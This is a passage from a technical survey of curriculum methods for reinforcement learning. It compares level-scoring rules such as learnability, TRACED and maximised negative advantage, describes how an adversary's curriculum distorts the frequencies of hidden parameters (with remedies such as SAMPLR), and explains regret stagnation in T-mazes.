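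Giving equal scores to all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than learnability but still beat replay and ACCEL, so much of learnability's benefit comes from leaving out levels the agent always solves or never solves. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 worked badly. A score that falls steadily as the success rate rises, which is close to regret, did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Using learnability as the score inside replay and ACCEL worked better than using MaxMC, so learnability helps even without the rest of the procedure.

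### The cost and limits of measuring success

SFL uses many extra simulation steps to fill its buffer. For a single robot, filling it once takes 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In the mazes, with 25,000 candidate levels, filling it takes 50 million steps and the updates use 6.6 million.

This takes little time on a fast simulator. Rutherford and colleagues ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel on a graphics processor, with no gradients to compute because the agent doesn't train on them. A full SFL run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay and 84 for the robust version. With four robots, SFL took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. They compared the four-robot results after equal numbers of updates, so SFL had over a third more computing time than ACCEL. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, the extra steps could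 take longer than training itself.

Measured success rates are also imprecise. If the agent's true success rate on a level is 0.05 and it plays the level four times, it has an 81 per cent chance of failing every time, in which case the program will discard the level as if it were impossible. The hardest solvable levels are the most likely to be discarded this way.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic levels with two outcomes. A walker's return can be anything from −100 to 300, so the walker has no success rate unless the designer picks a threshold. They suggest using the variance of returns over repeated attempts instead, since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. SFL also finds only levels that the random generator produces, so, like replay, it has difficulty in a very large parameter space.

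### TRACED and transition-prediction error

Cho and colleagues kept PVL and tried to supply what it leaves out. Their method, TRACED, trains another neural network to predict the agent's next observation from its history and its latest action. The average prediction error over an episode, ATPL, becomes part of the score:

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\text{ATPL}, \qquad \text{ATPL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t)$$

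Here $L_{\text{trans}}$ is the error at one step, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the mazes and 1.5 on the walker. The argument for the extra term starts by splitting regret at one step into an error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in future value. PVL addresses only the error in the value estimate. The difference in future value also depends on how well a model predicts what happens next.

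Cho and colleagues' theorem shows that wrong predictions can add at most a certain multiple of ATPL to the error in PVL. They conclude that adding this multiple to the score shrinks the error, but an upper limit on an error doesn't give its actual size, so the theorem doesn't establish that the new score is closer to regret. If PVL happens to be exactly right on some level, adding any prediction error makes the estimate worse. The PPO agent also doesn't use the prediction network to choose its actions, so a bad prediction doesn't in itself make it play badly. ATPL may work mainly by marking unfamiliar levels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that ATPL becomes noisy when transitions are highly random, because even a perfect model can't predict chance events.

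TRACED also gives higher scores to levels that seem to help the agent with other levels, an effect the paper calls co-learnability. After the agent trains on a batch of levels, TRACED measures how much the estimated regret falls on the levels replayed next. If the estimates for three levels go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the average drop is 0.1. Every level in the earlier batch gets that credit, because the formula doesn't separate their individual effects.

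Otherwise TRACED follows ACCEL's procedure. The table gives average success rates on 12 test mazes over ten runs:

| | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Robust replay | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ACCEL | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| TRACED | 0.66 | – |

TRACED was clearly faster, reaching in about 14 hours what robust replay reached in 32. Whether it ends up better is unclear, because Cho and colleagues report no result after 20,000 updates. They explain that in long single runs both TRACED and ACCEL peaked and then fluctuated. Over five runs on the walker, TRACED's average return after 10,000 updates was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL.

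It is unclear which part of the score contributes more to success, because two of the paper's experiments gave conflicting results. In one, removing the prediction error lowered success in the mazes from 0.70 to 0.40, while removing co-learnability lowered it only to 0.65. In the other, success was 0.60 without the prediction error and 0.50 without co-learnability. With five runs per variant, chance could explain much of the discrepancy.

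### Maximised negative advantage

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed a different formula, maximised negative advantage (MNA), which identifies episodes in which the agent reached a promising position and then lost it. They argue that PVL wrongly measures how much better than expected the agent does, when a hard level should make it do worse. MaxMC requires at least one good result on a level, which is least likely on the hardest levels.

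For each step $t$, the program looks $n$ steps ahead and finds the most promising point on the way, counting rewards already collected:

$$V_t^{\max,n} = \max_{0 \le j \le n}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^j V_{t+j}\right)$$

It then subtracts the agent's position after $n$ steps:

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = V_t^{\max,n} - \left(\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n V_{t+n}\right)$$

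The program averages this over all $n$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, which gives $\hat{G}_t^{\lambda}$, and then over the steps of the episode:

$$\text{MNA} = \hat{C}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat{G}_t^{\lambda}$$

The factor $\hat{C}$ is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without it, an impossible level could score highly whenever the value network overestimated the return.

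In the three-step episode with predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and with $\lambda$ close to 1, MNA is about 0.6 after a failure, because the agent reached a state it valued at 0.6 but received no reward. After a success, MNA is 0 because no prediction exceeded the final reward of 1. PVL is positive after a success and 0 after a failure.

MNA relies on the same value network that Rutherford and colleagues blamed for the failure of the other scores. It may still suffer less from the network's mistakes. If the network predicts $V$ at every step, MNA averages $V(1-p)$ on a level the agent has solved before, which is proportional to true regret. With a prediction of 0.85 on every level, the scores are:

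| Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

This is the most favourable kind of error for MNA. If the network's estimates are more optimistic on some levels than on others, those levels get higher scores whether or not the agent could do better there.

### How the scores compare

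Mead and colleagues tested several scores under the same conditions, with eight runs per method. The table shows average success rates on ordinary mazes, on mazes where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The last row gives the results for their dynamic generator, which fills in the level as the agent explores it.

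| | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Replay, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Dynamic generation, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

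The better scoring methods perform similarly in ordinary mazes but differ more in mazes with keys, because few random layouts require the key. In the mazes with keys, replay with PVL or MaxMC did worse than training on random levels, while replay with MNA did far better. SFL fell in between. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability misses something because it considers only whether the agent succeeded, not what happened along the way. PAIRED also did extremely poorly on these mazes, since its antagonist had no more practice with keys than the protagonist.

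Part of the ranking reverses in Sokoban, where, with ACCEL, MaxMC reached 0.51 and MNA only 0.21. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard, so Mead and colleagues think a score that favours easier levels may help there. SFL's near-total failure may have a similar cause, since an untrained agent solves hardly any random Sokoban levels and learnability can't rank levels that all score 0.

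MNA matters most for a generator that learns from the score. When Mead and colleagues trained their generator with PVL or MaxMC instead, the agents did no better than with random levels, and usually did worse. In larger mazes with keys, every method used MNA, so the results compare ways of finding levels. Dynamic generation and replay performed about equally on 17-by-17 grids, at 0.78 and 0.77, but on 21-by-21 grids dynamic generation reached 0.80 and replay 0.43. Dynamic generation took about 26 hours on the smaller mazes, compared with 7 for replay and 11 for SFL.

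These results don't overturn those of Rutherford and colleagues, because Mead and colleagues tested on hand-designed levels, where SFL had already shown little advantage in mazes, and didn't measure success on each agent's worst levels. The evidence on TRACED is weaker. Cho and colleagues compared it with SFL in JaxNav with four robots, using three runs and a fifth of the original number of updates, and found that the two performed comparably. Neither they nor Mead and colleagues compared TRACED with MNA.

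PVL has the weakest record of these scores, and MaxMC is hard to justify outside problems like Sokoban. For a pass-or-fail task on a fast simulator, measuring success directly is the simplest option and doesn't use the value network. MNA is the better choice when extra play takes a lot of time or compute, or when the important levels are rare. With any score, a designer can check the buffer by occasionally having the agent play a sample of stored levels ten times each. If the agent solves nearly all of them, the score is selecting levels the agent has already mastered.

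Like PAIRED's estimate, all these scores are misleading when success depends on chance. In the earlier example of a bridge that collapses half the time, PVL, MNA and learnability all average 0.25 and MaxMC is 0.5, even if the value network correctly predicts 0.5. More practice doesn't lower these scores.

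## Keeping hidden facts at their true frequency

An adversary changes how often the agent meets each kind of level. The designer wants this for features the agent can see. The change is harmful when the right action depends on something the agent can't observe, because the agent must then rely on how common each possibility is, and it learned those frequencies from the adversary's levels.

The earlier robot can't see whether the floor is icy, and its steps slide with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on a dry floor. Suppose 5 per cent of the floors where the robot will work are icy, but the adversary makes half of the training levels icy because they are harder. The table gives the probability of ice that the robot should infer at each frequency.

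| What has happened so far | 5% of floors icy | 50% of floors icy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 50% |
| One slide | 30% | 89% |
| Two slides in a row | 77% | 98% |
| Three slides in a row | 96% | 99.8% |

A robot with the beliefs in the right-hand column will creep along dry floors from its first step and conclude from a single slide that it is on ice. After three slides the two columns are nearly equal, so the distortion hardly matters.

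### When a change in frequency does harm

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. "Covariate shift" is a term from statistics for a difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it meets in use. Let $\bar{P}(\theta)$ be the true distribution of the free parameters and $\tau$ the agent's history. The value of following policy $\pi$ from then on is

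$$\bar{V}(\pi \mid \tau) = \sum_\theta \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta) \;\propto\; \sum_\theta \bar{P}(\theta)\, P(\tau \mid \theta)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$$

Here $V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$ is the agent's expected return if the level is $\theta$, and its weight, $\bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau)$, is the posterior probability of $\theta$ given the history $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $\bar{P}(\theta)$, how common $\theta$ is, times the likelihood of $\tau$ given $\theta$. Training on an adversary's levels replaces $\bar{P}(\theta)$ with the adversary's frequencies $P(\theta)$ but doesn't change the likelihood or $V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$.

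The replacement does harm if it changes which policy is best after some history. It can't do so when the history reveals $\theta$, meaning that only one value $\theta^*$ could have produced it. Every other term in the sum is then zero, so changing the frequencies only multiplies the remaining term by a constant. The 2022 paper requires the history to have probability 1 under $\theta^*$, which Jiang corrects in his thesis to any probability above zero. The adversary must also sometimes include $\theta^*$ in training, or the agent has no experience of it.

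The problem therefore arises only with hidden parameters, which papers call aleatoric. These are the free parameters that the agent can't infer from its history when it must act. The same parameter can be hidden at one moment and known at another. For example, an agent can't infer a floor's friction before its first step, but it can after slipping three times. A parameter can also stay hidden because the agent would lose too much by finding out, for example if it can only test a floor by risking a fall.

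Even an ordinary maze has hidden parameters by this definition. A robot at a junction can't see which branch leads to the goal, and if the adversary usually puts the goal on the left, the robot learns to try the left first. Researchers can ignore this bias in most maze experiments because those mazes have no true distribution for the adversary to distort.

Minimax regret offers no protection because its guarantee concerns the worst level, not the average in use. Jiang and colleagues call the guarantee misleading for this reason. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses a similar term, "curriculum-induced distribution shift", in studying a different question, whether a network can keep adapting while its training levels change.

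### The fruit task

Jiang and colleagues built a task in which the harm is easy to calculate. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of the two is right on each level, and the agent cannot observe which. The apple is right 70 per cent of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is right the other 30 per cent and gives a reward of 10. The wrong fruit gives no reward.

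Suppose a curriculum makes the apple right on 85 per cent of training levels. Leaving out the walk through the rooms, the expected payoffs are:

| Apple is right | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time (true) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 76.9% of the time (10/13) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% of the time | 2.55 | 1.50 |

The agent learns to eat the apple and then earns 2.1 in deployment, 30 per cent less than it could have. The curriculum needed to raise the apple's frequency by only seven percentage points to change the agent's choice.

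An adversary that maximises regret has a reason to do this. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on the others, so the adversary makes the apple right. If the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the adversary makes the banana right. At equilibrium the adversary makes the apple right 10/13 of the time and the agent eats it 3/13 of the time. The agent's regret is then 2.31 on both kinds of level. This regret is irreducible because any policy that lowers it on one kind raises it on the other. Under the true distribution this agent earns 2.79, so even perfect minimax regret training loses 7 per cent of the achievable return.

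Over ten runs of 200 million steps per method, robust level replay did worst. The share of levels on which the apple was correct swung widely during training, and the agent never settled on a fruit. Domain randomisation kept the true frequency but reached a return of only about 1.0, because without a curriculum the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Replay with the fruit held at its true frequency solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana. Its advantage shrank when the apple was correct 50 or 30 per cent of the time, because a larger shift is then needed to reverse the choice of fruit.

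Jiang and colleagues attribute the swings to the adversary seeking high regret. However, they scored levels by positive value loss, which is higher when the agent does better than it predicted. An agent that eats the banana does better than it predicted on levels where that is the right choice, even though its regret there is zero. The experiment shows that frequencies drift under replay and that the drift is harmful, but it doesn't establish that regret causes the drift.

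### Drawing hidden parameters from the true distribution

The simplest remedy is to take the hidden parameters out of the adversary's control. Whenever the adversary proposes a level, the program draws the values of these parameters from their true distribution. In the fruit task, the adversary chooses the rooms, and the program makes the apple the correct fruit 70 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this method naive grounding, using "grounding" for any method that makes the agent act optimally for the true distribution.

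If the hidden parameters depend on the visible ones, the program has to draw them at their frequency given the visible ones. For example, if ice is more common on mountain roads, the program should draw ice for a mountain road at the frequency of ice on mountain roads.

Naive grounding loses nothing in the fruit task, because the hidden fact affects only the last reward and the agent has no use for extra practice with either value. It does more harm when a rare condition affects the whole episode. In their driving experiment, Jiang and colleagues drew each track's ice rate from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of 6 per cent. The rate exceeds 40 per cent on only about one track in 2,100, so a driver trained at these frequencies gets almost no practice on very icy roads.

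### Training on fictitious transitions

Jiang and colleagues' other remedy, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the adversary keep control of the ice and corrects what the agent learns from it. It maximises

$$\bar{U}_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\bar{U}(\pi \mid \tau)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of histories in training and $\bar{U}(\pi \mid \tau)$ is the expected return after history $\tau$ under the true distribution. The adversary determines which situations the agent gets into, and the true distribution determines what can happen next.

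To do this, SAMPLR replaces each real transition in the training data with a fictitious one. Suppose the adversary has chosen a track with ice on 60 per cent of its tiles, and the car has driven over 20 tiles, 12 of them icy. The next transition goes like this:

1. The program copies the car's exact position and motion from the main simulator into a second simulator.
2. It calculates the posterior for the ice rate. After $N_+$ icy and $N_-$ clear tiles this is $\text{Beta}(1 + N_+,\, 15 + N_-)$, here $\text{Beta}(13, 23)$, with an average of 36 per cent.
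3. It draws an ice rate from this posterior and lays new ice on all the unvisited tiles of the second simulator accordingly.
4. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator carries it out and returns a reward $r'_t$ and a next state $s'_{t+1}$.
5. PPO learns from its usual one-step error, calculated with the fictitious reward and states. (The paper prints the formula for this error with the two value predictions swapped.)
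6. The main simulator continues on the adversary's track, and the program repeats the procedure at the next step.

The next tile is therefore icy 36 per cent of the time in the training data, although 60 per cent of the tiles on the adversary's track are icy. At the start of the same track, the next tile would be icy 6 per cent of the time. The agent practises driving after many slides without learning to expect ice before it has encountered any.

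SAMPLR's idea comes from off-belief learning, a method for training cooperative agents in which each agent learns as if its partners' earlier moves had come from a fixed, known policy. This prevents the agents from developing private codes. SAMPLR treats the adversary as a partner whose only move is to set up the level, and trains the agent as if that move had come from the true distribution.

SAMPLR's main requirements are a simulator that the program can reset to any state and a designer who knows the true distribution of the hidden parameters. The program also needs the posterior over those parameters. In the ice example it can compute this by counting tiles, but in most problems a network would have to learn it from example histories. If the designer's estimate of the true distribution is biased, the policy will be too, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of a system built on a wrong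 estimate of its users' demographics.

They also proved that SAMPLR's policy at equilibrium is close to optimal on every level, including rare ones. Writing $\bar{U}_\theta$ for the corrected return on histories that arise in level $\theta$, the policy satisfies

$$\bar{U}_\theta(\pi) \ge \bar{U}_\theta(\pi') - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } \pi'$$

The guarantee is that, after any history an icy road produces, the agent does nearly as well as the available evidence allows, though not necessarily as well as a driver who knew about the ice. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees this only on average, so the agent can still fail completely under a rare condition.

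### Driving on invisible ice

The driving experiment used the car-racing game with black ice. The agent can't see the ice and can't accelerate or brake on it. Jiang and colleagues trained ten runs of each method for 5 million steps and tested them on the 20 Formula One circuits, both at the true ice frequencies and with much more ice.

| Ice in testing | Randomisation | Uncorrected replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
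|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The clearest evidence that distorted frequencies do harm is the 75-point gap between naive grounding and uncorrected replay under the true distribution. The two methods differ only in what determines where the ice goes, and the gap is more than three times its standard error.

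SAMPLR and naive grounding perform equally well under the true distribution, so a designer who cares only about average performance gains nothing from the more complicated method. SAMPLR's advantage is on very icy roads, and at an ice rate of 40 per cent it scored more than twice as much as any other method. At 60 per cent and above, every method averaged below zero, so none of the drivers handled those conditions well.

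Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for SAMPLR's lead at 40 and 60 per cent, but their standard errors suggest weaker evidence. At 40 per cent, the lead over randomisation is about 2.4 standard errors, which with ten runs per method gives a p-value of a few per cent.

The agent encountered less ice under uncorrected replay than under randomisation, although one might expect replay to show it too much and make it overcautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret is higher on clear tracks because these are easier to drive and offer higher returns. Positive value loss may have contributed, since a clear track gives a driver the best chance of doing better than predicted. A designer therefore can't assume that a curriculum will over-represent hard cases, and should log how often each hidden condition occurs in training.

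Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about SAMPLR in other settings. It used an exact posterior and a perfect second simulator to separate the effect of the correction from errors in a learned model. The driving network also has no recurrent layer, so the agent can't remember how much ice it has encountered, whereas in the proof its actions can depend on the whole history. A run took 42 hours with SAMPLR and 24 hours with the other methods.

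If resetting a second simulator at every step is impractical, the designer can let the curriculum distort the frequencies at first and remove the distortion before training ends. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by penalising the difference between the sampling distribution and a target distribution, and steadily increasing the penalty. The agent then finishes training at the true frequencies, but it stops practising rare conditions, so it may lose some of what the early curriculum taught it.

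### When nobody knows the true distribution

Designers often have examples of real levels but not the distribution they came from. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran et al., 2024) starts from such a sample. Its test environment is a grid in which the agent has to find a goal but sees only its immediate surroundings. Moss is more common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. A generator that places tiles at random removes this relationship, so an agent trained on its levels has no reason to learn to follow moss.

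DRED trains a variational autoencoder on 512 sample levels. This network compresses each level into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the level from that list. DRED makes new levels by blending the lists of two existing ones. Early in training the agent plays mostly the original sample, and the share of generated levels rises gradually. Over five runs, DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 unseen levels, and on levels with nine times the area they solved three times as many. Robust replay and ACCEL, which both started from random levels, did poorly even on the 512 sample levels.

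Starting ACCEL from the sample wasn't enough, because its edits soon moved the levels away from the true distribution. A version that edited levels and kept the original sample prominent early on outperformed everything except full DRED. Much of the benefit therefore came from controlling the mix of original and edited levels, which is easy to add to other methods.

Garcin and colleagues point out that SAMPLR needs direct access to the true distribution, while DRED learns an approximation. But DRED does not correct the posterior, and its replay still samples high-scoring levels more often, so the frequencies of hidden facts can drift from their true values. A condition that occurs in one level in 1,000 is also more likely than not to be missing from a sample of 512 levels.

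Mixing real tasks into an adversary's curriculum is simpler still. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024), an adversary rewarded for regret generates tasks, but with a set probability the program uses a real task instead. This reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the fruit task, if the adversary makes the apple right 85 per cent of the time, real levels would have to make up more than 54 per cent of training for the banana to look better again.

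Measurements can narrow the distribution for a single robot or workplace. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025), which studies robots that handle flexible objects, infers a posterior for the simulator's parameters and trains on draws from it, producing an agent specialized for one real setting.

Without samples or measurements, designers usually randomise over a wide range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) explains that this range becomes the agent's prior belief. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if it puts almost no probability near that value, and that overly broad ranges make policies cautious without fixing their failures. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) also says that randomisation tends to produce overly conservative policies.

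Helping the agent identify the hidden parameter sooner can reduce the dependence on frequencies. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), a robot summarises its recent transitions as a symbol for its current situation, and its dynamics model uses that symbol. This suits friction or a changed load, where a few steps give a lot of information about the parameter. It can't help with the fruit, because nothing the agent observes before choosing gives any information about the hidden parameter.

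*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) does without frequencies and assumes only that the true environment belongs to a known set. Its method uses formal verification to find the environment in the set where the current policy does worst, improves the policy there, and repeats. It handled sets of more than 100,000 environments. In the fruit task, an agent following this worst-case rule eats the apple 10/13 of the time and averages 2.31 whichever fruit is right. If the apple is right 70 per cent of the time, an agent that knew this could average 3.0, which is 0.69 more.

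Whichever method the designer uses, measuring the trained policy separately under each hidden condition is useful. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) shows that when a fixed policy moves to a new distribution, its behaviour under each $\theta$ stays the same and only the weights in the average change. Suppose a policy always fails under a condition that makes up 1 per cent of training levels and succeeds on all the others. Its success rate is 99 per cent in training, but falls to 90 per cent if that condition makes up 10 per cent of real cases. With separate figures for each condition, the designer can calculate the average for any plausible true distribution without further training.

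## When the agent cannot tell levels apart

Hidden parameters can distort the frequencies an agent learns. They can also make high regret unavoidable on some levels. An adversary that maximises regret may then choose only those levels, and the agent stops improving on the others. Beukman and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024 and named it regret stagnation.

### Regret that no agent can remove

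The main example is a pair of T-mazes. The agent stands at a junction and must go left or right. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in the other, and nothing the agent sees shows which level it is in. The episode ends as soon as the agent moves, with a reward of 1 if it chose correctly and −1 if it didn't.

Regret compares the agent with the best policy for each level. When the goal is on the left, that policy is "always go left", which returns 1. It needs no better view than the agent's, but choosing it requires knowing the level in advance. The agent has to use one policy on both levels. If it goes left with probability $x$, its expected return is $2x-1$ when the goal is on the left and $1-2x$ when it is on the right, so its regrets are

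$$\text{Regret}_{\text{left}} = 2-2x, \qquad \text{Regret}_{\text{right}} = 2x$$

The agent's regrets on the two levels always add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. The agent does best by guessing evenly, which gives a regret of 1.0 on each level. This regret is irreducible, meaning that neither practice nor memory can lower it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, separate the two parts of regret. If $\Lambda$ is a distribution of levels, and $U_\Lambda$ and $\text{Regret}_\Lambda$ are averages over it, then

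$$\text{Regret}_\Lambda(\pi) = \left[\max_{\pi'} U_\Lambda(\pi') - U_\Lambda(\pi)\right] + \min_{\pi'} \text{Regret}_\Lambda(\pi')$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over policies with the same observations as the agent. The bracket is what the agent could still gain from a better policy, and the last term is the irreducible regret. If the goal is on the left half the time, every policy averages 0, so the bracket is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1. If the goal is on the left 80 per cent of the time, always going left averages 0.6 and the irreducible regret falls to 0.4.

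*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls the last term the minimum Bayesian regret and studies the distribution that makes it largest, which for the T-mazes is the even split. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), nature likewise picks the worst distribution for the agent without knowing the agent's policy.

Pure chance is different because it limits the best policy as well as the agent's, as with the earlier collapsing bridge. Monette and colleagues give the example of a level where the return can't exceed 0.7 out of 1, which leaves a regret of 0.3. That figure is correct only if some policy chosen for the level could reach 1.

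### How learning stops

Suppose the parameter space also contains ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, while at least one of the T-mazes always has a regret of 1 or more. An adversary that maximizes the true regret therefore never chooses an ordinary maze during training. It ends up choosing each T-maze half the time, with the agent guessing which one it is in.

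The two are then in equilibrium, and the agent has a minimax regret policy. But a policy that guesses in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze is also a minimax regret policy. Both policies have a largest regret of 1.0, so minimax regret ranks them equally, and the agent gets no experience that could lead it to the better one. The T-mazes are a counterexample to the usual argument, described by Rutherford and colleagues, that maximising regret should in theory produce levels on which the agent can continue to improve.

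The success guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved doesn't apply, since no policy succeeds on both T-mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee that does apply. On the levels where the agent will be used, a minimax regret policy's average return falls short of the best achievable by at most the minimax regret minus the irreducible regret on those levels. If the agent will only face ordinary mazes that a single policy can solve, this bound is $1.0 - 0 = 1.0$. No maze gives a return above 0.9, so even an agent that never solves a maze satisfies the guarantee.

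Stagnation can also be partial. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.3 and −0.3, their irreducible regret would be 0.3. The adversary would then choose ordinary mazes until the agent's regret on them fell to 0.3, which happens when the agent solves each maze in two thirds of its attempts. So the scale of the rewards on levels the agent can't master determines how well it learns the rest.

### Learnability has the same fault if the agent guesses

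Whether learnability avoids the problem depends on how the agent behaves in the T-mazes, even though the score, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$, doesn't involve a best achievable return. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the goal on the left and the second is for the goal on the right.

| Probability of going left | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
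| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 1.8 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2.0 | 0, 0 |

If the agent guesses left and right equally often, both T-mazes have a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. If it always goes left, both have a learnability of 0 and drop out of training.

A regret adversary prevents the agent from settling on one side, because if the agent prefers the left, the adversary chooses the level with the goal on the right. Learnability is the same for both T-mazes whatever the agent does, so it doesn't push the agent back towards an even guess. The agent may drift to one side by chance, or learn to prefer it because the goal is there more often in training. An entropy bonus counters this by rewarding the agent for guessing. Sampling for Learnability also has a safeguard, since half its training levels are new random ones and some of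 these would be ordinary mazes.

The usual estimates of regret have the same problem. If the value network correctly predicts a return of 0 in the T-mazes, positive value loss averages 0.5 there and maximum Monte Carlo is 1. An ordinary maze scores at most 0.225 and 0.9, respectively, if the network makes one accurate prediction for the whole episode.

*PACE* scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, as a sign that the agent has learned. This score could also be misleading on the T-mazes. An update on one T-maze makes a guessing agent more likely to turn left, and an update on the other reverses this, so the parameters keep changing but the agent doesn't improve.

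### Refining the minimax regret policy

As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It holds the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels, then trains its behaviour in all other situations.

They call a history realisable under a policy $\pi$ and a set of levels $\Theta'$ if it can occur when the agent follows $\pi$ on some level in $\Theta'$. Writing $\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')$ for the set of these histories, the refined game restricts the agent to policies of the form

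$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta') \\ \bar{\pi}(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ can be any policy. The adversary still maximises regret, but only over levels outside $\Theta'$.

The procedure starts from an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game and puts every level that the adversary uses there into $\Theta'$. It then solves the refined game, adds the new adversary's levels to $\Theta'$, and repeats until $\Theta'$ contains every level. Beukman and colleagues proved the following, assuming finitely many levels and an equilibrium in every round:

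- The agent's regret stays the same on every level already in $\Theta'$, because it only meets histories there after which it must act as before.
- Its largest regret on the remaining levels never rises, because it could always keep its previous policy.
- The policy is still a minimax regret policy for the whole parameter space after every round.
- After any history that can occur under the final policy, the agent acts optimally for some belief about which level it is in, and it updates this belief by Bayes' rule.

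The belief in the last result comes from an adversary's distribution and not from the true one, so the refinement doesn't correct distorted frequencies.

The constraint can also keep the agent's regret high on later levels. Suppose a third level looks exactly like the T-mazes, but the goal is always on the left and is worth 0.9, and going right earns nothing. The agent must keep guessing there, which leaves a regret of 0.45. In this case that regret is unavoidable, because guessing evenly is the only way to hold the regret on the T-mazes to 1.0.

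Beukman and colleagues also explain why two simpler definitions fail. One would require the policy to have minimax regret over the levels consistent with each possible history. Suppose two levels look the same at first but need different first actions, and the second observation reveals which level the agent is in. The policy would then need a different first action for each second observation, which is impossible because the agent takes its first action before it sees the second observation.

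The other would restart the regret calculation from the agent's current history. In their example, the agent sees a signal that names the correct one of two levels 99 per cent of the time, then bets 100 dollars on which level it is in. Betting on the signal wins 98 dollars on average in either level, for a regret of 2. But if the calculation restarts after the signal, the adversary can still choose either level. The minimax regret policy is then to ignore the signal and bet evenly, which has a regret of 100 in the full game. The refined game avoids this by changing behaviour only after histories that never occurred in earlier rounds.

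### ReMiDi on T-mazes and ordinary mazes

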